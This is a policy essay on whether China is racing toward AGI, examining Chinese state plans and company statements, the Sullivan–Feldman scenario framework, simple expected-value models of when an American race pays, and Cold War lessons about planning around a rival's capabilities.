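# What Follows for US Policy If China Is Not Pursuing AGI

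## What does it mean to say that China is not pursuing AGI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks, though definitions vary, as do opinions on how near it is. The leading American AI companies take it seriously as a goal, and US officials, executives and think tanks often describe the United States and China as racing to reach it. This view has shaped policy. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who works on AI risk and governance, and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher on Chinese AI, wrote in The Wire China in September 2025 that the Biden administration reportedly limited chip sales partly to secure an AGI lead over China. They added that American companies cite the race when they ask for energy infrastructure or an end to state regulation of AI.

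Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke dispute this picture, writing that "China does not appear to be racing towards AGI." They argue that Beijing mostly wants economic development and wants firms to use AI to achieve it. Many other analysts hold similar views. If they are right, some American policies rest on a false premise. Which policies do so depends on exactly what the analysts are right about, because "China is not pursuing AGI" can mean several things.

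The other terms in the debate are easier to define. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks, a much higher bar than AGI. The frontier means the most capable models at a given time and the work of building stronger ones. That work requires compute, the chips and data centers that developers need to train and run models. Adoption, which some writers call diffusion, is the use of existing AI by a country's firms, government and armed forces. Racing means prioritizing speed over other goals to reach AGI before a rival.

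A government can pursue AGI without racing, just as many governments have pursued nuclear fusion for decades without a near-term deadline. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke deny that China is racing. It would be much harder to deny that anybody in China is pursuing AGI.

### Four claims under one phrase

Chinese leaders may not want AGI. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke find it unclear whether the top leadership regards AGI as a desirable goal. A one-party state has an obvious motive for reluctance. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, reported that the regime worries most about AI turning against it, and cited a public warning by China's spy chief, Chen Yixin, about AI and "cognitive warfare against China". If leaders do not want AGI, the United States has no race with China to win by moving faster, and China would give up very little by agreeing to a shared limit on AGI.

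China's leaders may also want AGI but not expect it soon. According to Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke, most of China's influential policy advisers see current methods as a promising step toward AGI but probably not enough to reach it. One striking demonstration could change that belief, so Washington would have to treat China's lack of urgency as temporary and consider how announcements by US labs might end it.

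A different claim is that Beijing wants AGI but lacks the compute to build it. If so, American export controls are a major reason China is not in a race for AGI, and loosening them could start one.

Chinese leaders may also intend to be fast followers, letting American firms pay for the breakthrough and then copying it. One way to copy is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If so, an American race to AGI would also speed up China's progress, and protecting models from theft and distillation may do more good than reaching AGI a few months earlier.

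These four meanings overlap. An official who thinks AGI is twenty years off has good reason to use scarce chips for factory software today and copy the Americans later if they turn out to be right. But the four imply different Chinese behavior when circumstances change, such as when China gets more chips or an American lab announces success, and US policy has to prepare for those cases.

### What Beijing has put in writing

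The Chinese state's main policy on AI adoption is *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), usually called AI Plus. The State Council, China's cabinet, issued it in August 2025 to push AI into six fields: science, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance and global cooperation. Its dated targets concern use. The "penetration rate" of new-generation smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with some independence) should exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, and China should have become a "smart society" by 2035.

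The cabinet's 90% target for 2030 covers agents and devices, including AI-powered phones and connected cars, but the cabinet did not say what the 90% is a share of. VandeHei describes the target as integrating AI across 90% of the economy, which is much more than the cabinet promised. As part of AI Plus, the cabinet asked not only for adoption but also for research into new model architectures and breakthroughs in "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters. A country would want both whether it was pursuing AGI or trying to serve a billion users cheaply.

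The National People's Congress' *China 15th Five Year Plan* (2026), which dates from March and runs to 2030, has the same order of priorities. AI Plus gets its own chapter. AGI gets a clause in the previous chapter, "explore development paths for general AI", at the end of a sentence that encourages work on agents, robots and the like. (The English version in EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)* has "actively exploring", but the Chinese has no word for "actively".) The plan is just as tentative on hardware, promising feasibility studies for ultra-large computing clusters rather than the clusters themselves. It uses more urgent language elsewhere: for integrated circuits, machine tools and several other bottlenecks, it prescribes "unconventional measures" and "decisive breakthroughs".

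Even the one clause is ambiguous. The Chinese term, 通用人工智能, can mean either AGI in the American sense or general-purpose AI, a system that handles many kinds of task. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) takes it in the American sense and calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. Johanna Costigan, one of the specialists in DigiChina's Stanford forum *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), leaned toward "general-purpose". She also pointed out that the government's work report for 2026, which covers a single year, omits the term. She infers that officials consider general AI worth researching over several years but not urgent. Costigan calls the clause the nearest the plan comes to AGI. That is not quite right, because a box on brain science includes the aim of building a "brain-inspired general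 intelligence system". But that aim gets only half a line, after the treatment of brain diseases, which does not make it a national priority.

The argument over the term predates the plan. In 2025 ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, staged a debate between a Believer, who holds that China is racing to AGI, and a Skeptic. The Believer's strongest official evidence is the account of a Politburo meeting in spring 2023, at which the leadership stressed developing 通用人工智能 (literally "general artificial intelligence"). The Skeptic replies that *People's Daily*, the Party newspaper, explained the term a couple of months later as AI that can do multiple tasks. When the industry ministry then invited projects on the subject, it listed it alongside the metaverse and envisioned data centers with 1,024 processors, far smaller than American clusters.

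Xi Jinping's own line has been consistent with the Skeptic's reading. In *China's AI Strategy*, Rinehart (2025) pointed to an April 2025 Politburo study session whose official message was to "maintain an application-oriented approach". He also cited an earlier ChinaTalk observation that some delegates at the legislature's annual meeting in 2023 cheered for an AGI moonshot, but a year later most saw AGI as a distant goal with little bearing on China's economic troubles.

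Nobody in this literature has found a national AGI project. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke saw no sign of major investment in anything like the Manhattan Project, and neither did ChinaTalk. The closest candidate is a five-year, 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) support program that the Bank of China announced in January 2025, with every major ministry at the launch. The bank meant the money for the whole AI industry, including robotics, biomanufacturing and low-altitude aircraft, and state banks are not known for funding highly speculative projects, though the Believer treats the program as proof of commitment. A secret project remains possible, but it would have to exist alongside years of public instructions to officials and firms to spend their effort elsewhere.

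AI is still important to Beijing. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, counted 52 mentions of AI in the new plan, up from six in the 2021 plan. He also warned against treating China and the United States as opposites, since planners in both countries present AI as crucial to strategic competition and want to accelerate its development as well as its spread. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* seems about right in saying that Beijing puts broad deployment first "rather than focusing exclusively on frontier innovation", which leaves room for a fair amount of frontier work.

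### Other races, and the reasons for them

Even if China is not racing to build AGI, it is competing in other AI races. Kyle Chan's *China is running multiple AI races* (Brookings, 2026) describes three: efficiency, adoption and what he calls physical integration.

Efficiency means getting more out of limited chips and memory. Chinese labs use mixture-of-experts designs, which run only part of a model on any given input, and quantization, which stores the model's numbers in a coarser format. Alibaba's version can halve the memory a model needs without a loss of performance. Some of the apparent efficiency may come from distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. Anthropic has reported that three Chinese labs, including DeepSeek, distilled its models on a large scale, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind have made similar reports. Chan thinks distillation is at most a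 partial explanation, because the Chinese labs also publish real innovations that American AI leaders recognize.

Chan uses "adoption" largely to mean adoption by the rest of the world, which other writers would count as exports. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. Chinese models have overtaken American models in cumulative downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. Physical integration covers driverless taxis, delivery drones, phones that operate apps for their owners, and humanoid robots, which several Chinese firms are trying to produce by the thousand.

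Chan gives two causes for this pattern, and they support different readings of Chinese intentions. The first is that US export controls and weaker finances make it nearly impossible for Chinese firms to match American ones on compute. The second is that the state steers money and attention toward adoption and robotics. Firms that build small, cheap models because they cannot get chips would behave differently once they had chips, while firms that build such models because the government and their customers want them might not.

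In the ChinaTalk debate, the Believer argues that Chinese firms would build giant clusters if they had the chips. The Skeptic answers that China added an estimated one million or more AI chips in 2024, enough in principle for several clusters of 100,000, but that their owners scattered them over many small, under-used sites. In the Skeptic's view, nobody believed in AGI enough to gather the chips in one place. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium, writing for DigiChina a year later, also describes fragmented data centers competing for a limited pool of chips, but she attributes the problem to state-owned firms and agencies that prefer to keep computers on their own premises.

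The Skeptic has a slightly stronger argument here. A count of chips does not show how good they were or whether anyone could have bought them up. Scarcity and disbelief also reinforce each other, because investors have less reason to believe in a project that they could not supply with chips. Chan notes that after Washington relaxed its controls on Nvidia's H200 chip, Beijing restricted imports of it to favor domestic chipmakers, which counts against shortage as the only explanation. A government that expected AGI within a couple of years would probably have taken the chips, but one that expected it in ten and wanted to reach it without depending on Nvidia might well have restricted them.

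### What the companies want

The evidence that China is pursuing AGI comes mostly from firms. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has said "Our destination is AGI," one of several such statements that ChinaTalk collected. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, called AGI the company's "ultimate goal" as Alibaba committed more than 380 billion yuan (about $52 billion) over three years to cloud and AI hardware. Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI called AGI the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years. Robin Li of Baidu sounds more doubtful, saying that the most powerful models are far from AGI and that nobody yet knows how to get there, but DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are among China's strongest developers.

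During 2026 discussion shifted to recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves the process of building AI. Chow (2026), in *China races against US for AI's holy grail*, explains that many people in the field think whoever gets there first could gain a permanent lead. Chow reports that Luo Fuli, who leads Xiaomi's model development, predicted at a state-backed technology forum in March that "self-evolution" would be the biggest AI trend of the coming year. *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* (CNA, 2026) reports that by September researchers from leading Chinese universities and technology companies had published a five-stage path to such systems. In November Li (2026), in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI*, reported that Tang Jie, co-founder of Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai), considers self-improvement a critical pathway to AGI that also brings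 new risks for human oversight.

These firms have actually built something more modest. Tang gave an example in September, which 吕 (2026) reported for the business outlet Yicai in *智谱创始人唐杰：递归式自我改进最小循环已出现*. Zhipu had moved a new model onto Chinese-made chips in two weeks and raised its throughput 3.2 times, with an agent running on one of the company's own models doing most of the work. Tang thinks the checked results of such tasks make good training material for the next model. This is a useful loop of a kind, but the agent's work was engineering on the systems that run a model, which falls short of inventing better models. Tang himself said that full self-improvement was still far off.

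AGI may also mean something tamer to these executives than it does in Washington. Wu defines it as AI that can perform more than 80% of human capabilities, and observes that since wages make up half of world output, whoever achieves it will have created the world's largest industry. This is a commercial forecast and has little to do with the American fear of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let one country lastingly dominate the others. In *Trump on superintelligence*, a survey of recent Chinese statements, jacquesthibs (2026) gives the impression that Chinese AI companies are "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled", meaning they are convinced about AGI but much less so about superintelligence. However, the same survey reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and a company that achieved this could get close to superintelligence without having a theory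 of it.

Whether China is pursuing AGI depends partly on how much company ambitions count as the country's. In *China's Approach to AI*, Yu (2026) sums up the relationship between the state and companies with an official slogan, "The government builds the stage, enterprises put on the show". The state plans energy and data centers together, moves computing to western provinces where power is cheap, and guarantees demand for domestic chips. Firms then compete with this support. A founder can therefore pursue AGI with infrastructure that officials built for hospitals and factories. Officials also have many ways to hold a founder back. Baidu, for example, had a demonstration version of its chatbot in March 2023 and then waited months for a license to release it to the public.

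ChinaTalk also distinguishes between the state and firms. It judges the Skeptic's case stronger overall, especially on government policy. It says the question "Is China racing to AGI?" wrongly treats China as a single actor, when founders dream of AGI, policymakers want practical results, and investors waver.

### How much confidence the evidence allows

We can be very confident that official Chinese policy puts AI adoption first. The cabinet, the legislature and Xi have all said so at length, and have attached targets and money to it. The Chinese state was probably not racing toward AGI when it wrote these documents, though this is less certain. The claim that China is not pursuing AGI is false if "China" includes DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, and doubtful even if it means only the state, which has told researchers to explore paths to AGI.

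Much less is known about why the state is not racing. The explanation that leaders do not want AGI is the weakest of the four, because the Politburo has encouraged work on something at least close to it. A combination of doubt that AGI is near and a shortage of chips fits most of the record. The fast-follower explanation fits how some firms behave, but neither AI Plus nor the five-year plan presents fast following as a strategy. All of this is inference from texts that officials wrote for several audiences, and a government that had decided to race might not announce it.

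The evidence is also aging. ChinaTalk's arguments date from early 2025, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke's article from that September, and the five-year plan from March 2026, before most of the Chinese discussion of self-improvement. In November 2026 the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned of an "intelligence explosion", so Beijing is now familiar with the idea. Past documents cannot rule out a Chinese decision to start racing.

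American policymakers therefore have to treat "China is not racing" as a hypothesis. The useful questions are what the United States should do differently if the Chinese state is not racing, whether the answer depends on why it is not racing, and what the consequences would be if the United States acted on the hypothesis and it was wrong.

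## Which US choices depend on China's goals, and which do not?

Some American AI policies make sense only if China is racing, and others make sense whatever China does. In their January 2026 Foreign Affairs essay, *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman, a Yale law student who used to build AI systems for the US government, propose a way to sort these policies. They start from three questions with two possible answers each.

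The first question is whether AI is heading for superintelligence or will stay "bounded and jagged". Bounded means stuck at some limit for at least a while, and jagged means excellent at some things, such as mathematics and coding, but weak at others, such as judgment. The second is whether rivals can copy a breakthrough quickly, through theft, distillation or leaked weights (the numbers a model learns in training), or whether copying also takes hardware, data and expertise that are hard to reproduce. The third is whether China is racing to the frontier or spending its money elsewhere because it expects to be able to imitate later.

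The answers combine into eight possible worlds. China races in the odd-numbered worlds, and each of these is paired with an even-numbered world that has the same technology but where China does not race. Comparing the worlds in each pair isolates the effect of China's goals. The table summarizes Sullivan and Feldman's recommendations.

| Technology | China races | China does not race |
|---|---|---|
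| Superintelligence reachable, copying hard | World 1: possible emergency mobilization; the tightest enforceable export controls; a fragile mutual restraint deal with China | World 2: high research spending but no emergency program; room to slow down alone; secure access for allies |
| Superintelligence reachable, copying easy | World 3: race defensively and harden the country against attack; export controls at best buy time; a deal with China is hard but more viable | World 4: holding back is more attractive but risky; use any brief lead to build defenses; invest in robotics and AI exports |
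| Bounded AI, copying hard | World 5: steady research and industrial policy; export controls still valuable; fast adoption at home and fast AI exports | World 6: a comfortable lead; attention to safety and shared prosperity; export safe systems rather than as many as possible |
| Bounded AI, copying easy | World 7: match or beat China's pace; export controls of little use and possibly harmful; finance AI exports and release open models | World 8: a weaker case for public spending on the frontier; investment follows revenue; AI exports are the main contest |

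The biggest change is in the top row. In World 1, Sullivan and Feldman would consider a "Manhattan Project 2.0". The president might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives him broad power over private industry for national defense. Washington would have to choose between a single central project, which is easier to guard, and several competing labs, which might reach AGI sooner. In World 2, the United States would need none of this and could pace its frontier work so that safety kept up, without asking China for anything in return.

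In the bottom row, whether China is racing barely changes the US plan. Worlds 7 and 8 are both contests to get American systems used abroad, much like the earlier contest over 5G mobile networks. If China is racing, the US also needs to keep up at the frontier for cyber, biological and military security, while the case for public money is weaker if it is not. The disagreement is therefore about budgets, whereas in the top row the choice is between a wartime program and a voluntary slowdown.

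China's goals matter more in the top row because coming second there is much worse. If superintelligence is reachable and hard to copy, even a narrow lead might be decisive. If AI is bounded, the runner-up loses markets and some military edge but can recover. Easy copying also reduces the advantage of arriving first, though Sullivan and Feldman point out that a brief lead could still matter if progress kept compounding. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) argues that superintelligence would transform US strategy and could arrive in three to five years if current trends in model scaling hold, but that it "is not a given".

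Diplomacy also depends on China's goals, though less obviously. Sullivan and Feldman discuss restraint agreements with Beijing only in Worlds 1 and 3, where China is racing. In World 2, where China is not racing, the task is to reassure other countries, because the United States alone would hold a frightening amount of power.

They also discuss export controls only for the four worlds where China races. In World 7, they expect the controls to achieve little and perhaps do harm. In World 3, chip controls are nearly useless if copying is easy because China has a good alternative to American chips, but the controls would delay China somewhat if copying relies on theft or distillation. For World 2, they recommend protecting compute, though only in general terms, and stopping Chinese buyers from acquiring the intellectual property of failed American AI firms. They take no position on chip sales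 in Worlds 4, 6 and 8. This is a serious gap for anyone who thinks China is not racing, since chip sales are among the choices Washington faces.

*The Tech High Ground* (Sullivan, 2026), published in Foreign Affairs, argues that China has been running "another" race, for production, scale and control of critical inputs. Sullivan still wants strict chip controls because computing power speeds up nearly every other field of science and military technology, so his case for them does not depend on China racing to AGI. He helped make the policy he is defending, and the full case for and against it involves more than China's intentions.

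### What stays the same

Sullivan and Feldman think the US will need compute, energy, talent, basic research, advanced manufacturing and close work with allies in most futures. China's goals affect how urgent these needs are more than whether they are worth meeting. A new power plant can supply a giant training run in World 1 or ordinary business software in World 8, and a talented immigrant engineer is useful in both.

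*The Tech High Ground* provides a partial check on this because it starts from the premise that China is competing for something other than AGI. Sullivan still asks for much the same policies as in his other list: easier immigration for scientists and engineers, a return to the federal research funding levels of the 1960s, more clean energy, faster construction permits and wider adoption of new technology. Because both lists are his, the overlap is weak evidence that the policies are right, but it does show that one can argue for them without assuming China is racing to AGI.

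The value of securing model weights depends less on China's goals than on how easy copying is. When copying is hard, a theft could give China something it would otherwise lack for years. In World 7, where rivals can reproduce everything, Sullivan and Feldman expect secrecy to achieve little and suggest releasing or widely licensing safe versions of key systems. If China plans to be a fast follower, the case for guarding American labs is, if anything, stronger, so doubts that China is racing are a poor reason to relax security. Sullivan called easy copying "totally credible" in a February interview, PBS's *Fmr. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on China, the U.S. & the AI Race* (2026), and said that American labs regard distillation as a big problem.

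The federal government controls the pace of frontier AI development only indirectly. Segal compares about $3.3 billion of federal spending on nondefense AI research in fiscal year 2025 with more than $109 billion of private American investment in AI in 2024. Sullivan and Feldman note that officials can influence firms through permits, procurement, tax credits and what they say. When senior officials call AI leadership a national priority, investors expect favorable rules and take larger risks. Such statements may affect investors more than money from Congress does. Race rhetoric is therefore a policy choice, and unlike energy or talent policy, it loses most of its justification if China is not racing.

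### Using the framework, and where it strains

Sullivan and Feldman want policymakers to choose a base case, the world they find most likely, and test each proposal against it. Policymakers would then hedge by looking for policies that work in several worlds, can be reversed, or limit the worst outcomes in dangerous worlds such as World 1. The National Security Council would stress-test policy against all eight worlds, and the intelligence agencies would watch for signals such as faster copying or a shift in Chinese investment. Sullivan and Feldman do not say which world they think the United States is in. Matan Chorev and Joel Predd of RAND, a policy research organization, put more weight on bad outcomes, as their title suggests (*America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, 2025). They recall that the September 11 attacks, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine upset the plans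 of three presidents.

The method is sensible, and it makes people state assumptions they usually leave out. Sullivan remarked on PBS that the heads of major American labs would say the country is already in World 1. Someone who argues with them about export controls may really be disagreeing about how close superintelligence is.

The China axis is the weakest part of Sullivan and Feldman's framework. They admit that Chinese institutions may act differently from one another, but expect the country as a whole to come close to either racing or not racing. That conflicts with Kyle Chan's account for Brookings of several Chinese races, and with the split between China's leaders, who want factory software, and its best labs, which want AGI. The American journalist Derek Thompson interviewed a dozen specialists for *How China Thinks About AI* (2026) and found that the old certainty about China's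 lack of interest in AGI was weakening. One of them, Martin Chorzempa, thinks Chinese labs are more serious about AGI than most people believe, but also says they see themselves as fast followers who can piggyback on American work on safety and security. Labs that fit this description belong in both the racing and not-racing columns of the table.

Sullivan and Feldman suggest using probabilities for intermediate cases, so that partial Chinese investment raises the odds of a close pursuit. Experts can also place their answers between defined scenarios, as in the CFR survey that Jessica Brandt and Segal present in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, which describes four worlds and shows the answers on a scatterplot. Neither method distinguishes between China's possible reasons for not racing, such as a shortage of chips or doubt about AGI, though different events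 would end each of them. Sullivan and Feldman also suggest that a China that is not racing might build the occasional large model to goad the United States into focusing on the frontier. They offer no evidence for this motive, but if they are right, Beijing wants the United States to race.

The axes also affect one another. Sullivan and Feldman acknowledge that whether China races will depend partly on how Beijing judges the pace of AI progress. They write that China would probably start racing "overnight" if the United States reached superintelligence in World 2. World 2 may therefore be an early stage of World 1, and China's goals are most likely to change in the case where they matter most.

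Finally, none of Sullivan and Feldman's axes covers how dangerous superintelligence would be. They would add one if superintelligence came clearly within reach. That seems late, because if China is not hurrying, accident risk is the main reason for the United States not to hurry either.

### When does racing pay?

A simple calculation brings the danger in. It is illustrative: the units are arbitrary and nobody has measured the quantities.

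Suppose the United States can either race or hold back. Racing adds an expected accident cost, A, whatever China does, because labs in a hurry take less care. It brings a benefit, G, only if China is racing, because only then can it stop China from arriving first. If p is the probability that China races, the expected gain from racing is

p × G − A

and racing pays only if p is greater than A/G.

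If A = 2, the threshold is 20% when G = 10 and 50% when G = 4. Two advisers might both think there is a 30% chance that China is racing. The one who believes that G is 10 expects a gain of 3 − 2 = 1 and recommends racing. The one who believes that G is 4 expects 1.2 − 2 = −0.8 and recommends holding back. They disagree only about G, so better intelligence on China would lead them to the same recommendation only if it moved their estimate below 20% or above 50%.

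If A is larger than G, racing is never worthwhile, even against a China that is certain to race. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts similarly argues that going fast is not clearly good, "even selfishly". But racing may also bring benefits unrelated to China, such as earlier medicines, which reduce A. If those benefits exceed the harm from accidents, the United States should race whatever China's goals are.

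In the formula, p hardly affects the case for energy, talent and security, unlike the case for speed, because those three add little accident risk and are useful whether or not China races.

### What if American racing makes China race?

So far we have assumed that p is a fact about China that American policy cannot change. Mateusz, a writer at the research group Convergence Analysis, disputes this in *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*. He points out that the Manhattan Project and the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki led the Soviet Union to build its own nuclear weapons. He sees a risk that a similar national program to build AGI, which a congressional advisory commission has called for, would trigger the race that was supposed to justify it.

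Suppose the chance that China races is 15% if the United States holds back and 40% if the United States races. With A = 2 and G = 10, an official should enter 15% into the formula, the chance that China would race anyway. The result is 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, which favors holding back. Entering 40% would give 4 − 2 = 2 and wrongly make the case for racing look strong. It would count the 25% of cases in which China races only because the United States does, and in those cases American racing at best cancels out a danger it created.

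It may not cancel the danger completely, because two countries in a race might have more accidents or come closer to war. Call this remaining harm R, and write p₀ for China's probability of racing if the United States holds back and p₁ for its probability if the United States races. Racing then pays only if

p₀ > (A + (p₁ − p₀) × R) / G

With R = 3, the provoked race adds 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 to the loss from racing, bringing it to 1.25, and the threshold for p₀ rises from 20% to 27.5%. If China speeds up after a US announcement, that does not show the announcement was wise, because the threshold applies to p₀ and not to the probability that China is racing after the announcement.

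American racing could also lower p if Beijing decided that it had no chance. Haotian Ding of Renmin University models both effects for AI labs in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026). In this model, a lab publishes proof that its AI has a dangerous capability. A rival learns from the proof that rushing is risky, but also that the lab may be ahead. The rival sometimes speeds up despite the danger if it thinks it can still catch up and the evidence of progress is strong enough. If the lead looks insurmountable, news of progress discourages it. As a real example of a quick reaction, Ding cites OpenAI's report that it started work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumors of a breakthrough elsewhere. Governments usually move more slowly than labs, but the model suggests that American racing is most likely to provoke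 China while the lead is small enough to close.

China also has options other than racing or giving up, such as starting a conflict. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a state about to gain a decisive strategic advantage and a rival that cannot tell whether the state would use that advantage to violate the rival's sovereignty. The rival sees a signal of the state's intentions, then decides whether to start a conflict before the advantage arrives. In that setting, what China expects the US to do with a lead matters as much as the size of the lead, and R could be very large.

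### Why people disagree about A and G

Estimates of A and G vary so much that they often settle the argument regardless of China's goals. A is the chance of disaster that racing adds, multiplied by the harm the disaster would do. If racing added two percentage points to the chance of a disaster with a harm of 100, A would be 2. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a country racing to superintelligence runs a 15% risk of catastrophe. On the same scale, A would be 15, which is higher than either value of G above. The paper cites surveys in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, which makes 15% a defensible guess. But that figure compares racing with a complete pause. A country that only slowed down would keep some of the risk, so racing instead of slowing down would add less than 15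 percentage points.

The LessWrong post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* argues that if the other side has stopped, building superintelligence is worthwhile only when the chance of disaster is below W/(W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the badness of a disaster. The limit is 10% if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The harm of losing to China does not appear in the formula, because a country that has stopped cannot win. If China is not racing, then, fear of a Chinese victory gives the United States no reason to build, and only the value of winning can justify the risk.

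The economist David Tan challenges the assumption that A is the same whatever China does. In Tan (2025), *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a disaster ruins both sides, whoever causes it. If the rival will rush anyway, waiting offers no protection, so the disaster cancels out of the decision about when to deploy. In its purest form, Tan's argument removes A from the calculation here whenever China races and leaves it only when China does not. Racing is then worthwhile if p is greater than A/(A + G), which lowers the thresholds from 20% to about 17% and from 50% to about 33%. However, Tan treats the rival's acceleration as the default and second place as nearly worthless. The argument has much less force for people who doubt that China is racing, because they reject that default.

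A could also be higher when both countries race. Roussel and colleagues find that the temptation to cut corners is greatest when the two are nearly even. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee and a prominent advocate of an American race, agrees that a tight race would be the most dangerous kind. He concludes that the United States needs a bigger lead. Someone who thinks American speed would cause the tight race could accept his premise and conclude that the United States should not race.

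G has more parts than A, so there is more room to disagree about it. Suppose the harm to the United States from Chinese dominance through superintelligence is 100. If there is a 50% chance that superintelligence could bring such dominance, and racing would change who gets it in 20% of those cases, then G = 10. If those percentages are 40% and 10% instead, G = 4. No evidence could distinguish between these estimates today, yet the difference between them moves the threshold from 20% to 50%.

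Aschenbrenner compares the military advantage of superintelligence only with that of nuclear weapons, which implies a very high G. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Thompson that he doubts AI would bring a decisive strategic advantage, and that nuclear security specialists find it hard to accept that AI could neutralize a country's deterrent. Mateusz notes that the United States failed to impose its will on Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq despite being far more powerful than any of them. These wars are imperfect analogies for superintelligence, but they count against the assumption that a large technical lead would bring control.

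G also depends on how well the loser does. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND model, gives the country that comes second a positive payoff, since it can adopt the winner's technology. In this model, cooperation becomes more stable when the perceived costs of AGI exceed the advantage of arriving first. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also from RAND, reaches a compatible result using other games. In those games, powerful new weapons and the option of a preemptive strike make competition worse, while shared existential risk could create conditions for cooperation. The 2025 model assumes that the two countries are alike and see the same benefits and risks, so its results are a better guide to World 1 than to World 2, where the two governments want different things.

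Evidence about China's goals decides how fast the US should move only for people whose threshold falls within the plausible range for p, the probability that China will race. Someone who thinks that A is 2 and G is 100 would race if p were anything above 2%, and no study of Chinese documents could make anyone 98% sure that China will not race. Aschenbrenner's case depends even less on China's current goals, because it rests on what China could do if it tried. He writes of what will happen "once the CCP wakes up to AGI", so he can grant that the Chinese leadership is not racing yet.

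## Should the United States plan for what China can do, whatever it intends?

Aschenbrenner's argument about what China could do once it "wakes up to AGI" follows an old rule of defense planning. The rule is that a government should prepare for what a rival can do, because it cannot be sure what the rival wants and the rival may change its mind. If the rule holds for AI, the evidence about Chinese goals hardly matters, and Washington should plan as if China were racing.

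### The rule and the reasons for it

In 1958 the political scientist J. David Singer wrote the perception of threat as a product:

perceived threat = estimated capability × estimated intent

Following the rule means fixing intent at its maximum, so that only capability can change the answer.

The classic case for doing so comes from Eyre Crowe, a senior clerk at the British Foreign Office. In January 1907 he wrote a memorandum on Germany, which was building a large battle fleet. Crowe thought that Germany might be seeking supremacy deliberately, or might be drifting toward it without much of a plan. He concluded that Britain did not have to decide which, because Germany could adopt a deliberate plan at any stage, and an unplanned German supremacy would be "as formidable a menace to the rest of the world" as a planned one. His reasoning applies easily to AI. If China bought a million chips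 to run factory software, it would still have them if it later decided to pursue AGI.

John Mearsheimer later built a theory on this point in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001). He argued that great powers have to fear each other because none can be certain of another's intentions and no higher authority will protect them.

The best evidence for planning around what a rival can do comes from cases where analysts misjudged what it intended. On September 19, 1962, US intelligence agencies concluded that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put nuclear missiles in Cuba because it had never taken that kind of risk before. An American spy plane photographed the missile sites less than four weeks later. In 1973 Israeli intelligence watched Egyptian troops mass along the Suez Canal but discounted the buildup, believing that Egypt would not attack until it had weapons that could strike deep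 inside Israel. Egypt attacked on October 6. In both cases the analysts knew that the rival was able to act but judged that it was unlikely to.

Leaders can also change their minds faster than they can build forces. A Chinese leader might truthfully say today that he has no plan to race, then order a crash program next year after a shock. Even perfect intelligence on his intentions would reveal only the current plan. This is probably the strongest argument for applying the rule to AI, since a single American breakthrough could convince Beijing that AGI is near.

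### What the rule cost in the Cold War

The problem with this rule is that the rival can follow it too. Thomas Sanderson, recently retired as the Foreign Office's top official, made a similar point in his reply to Crowe. He wrote that to a foreigner reading the British press, the empire must look like a sprawling giant with gouty fingers and toes, screaming whenever anyone came near.

Political scientists call it a security dilemma when steps that one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe and respond in kind. Robert Jervis's 1978 article "Cooperation under the Security Dilemma" argues that the dilemma's severity depends on whether attacking is easier than defending and whether weapons for attack look different from weapons for defense. If attackers have the advantage and the weapons look alike, the situation is "doubly dangerous". Even a state that wants only to be left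 alone has to arm early, and its neighbors cannot tell its arms from preparations for war. If defenders have the advantage and the weapons look different, a peaceful state can protect itself while showing that it is peaceful.

AI does badly on the second test because a data center looks the same from outside whether it is running a chatbot or developing cyberweapons. Its result on the first depends on how far the technology advances. If superintelligence could bring a decisive strategic advantage, the world would be close to Jervis's worst case, but if AI's capabilities stay limited, both countries can wait with less risk.

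The "bomber gap" of the 1950s gives an idea of the cost of planning for what a rival can do. At a Soviet air show in 1955, the same few heavy bombers apparently flew past more than once, making the fleet look much larger than it was. Some American forecasts soon ran as high as 800 Soviet heavy bombers by about 1960. The Soviet Union ended up with fewer than 200, but by then Congress had added roughly $900 million to the Air Force's budget to close a gap that did not exist.

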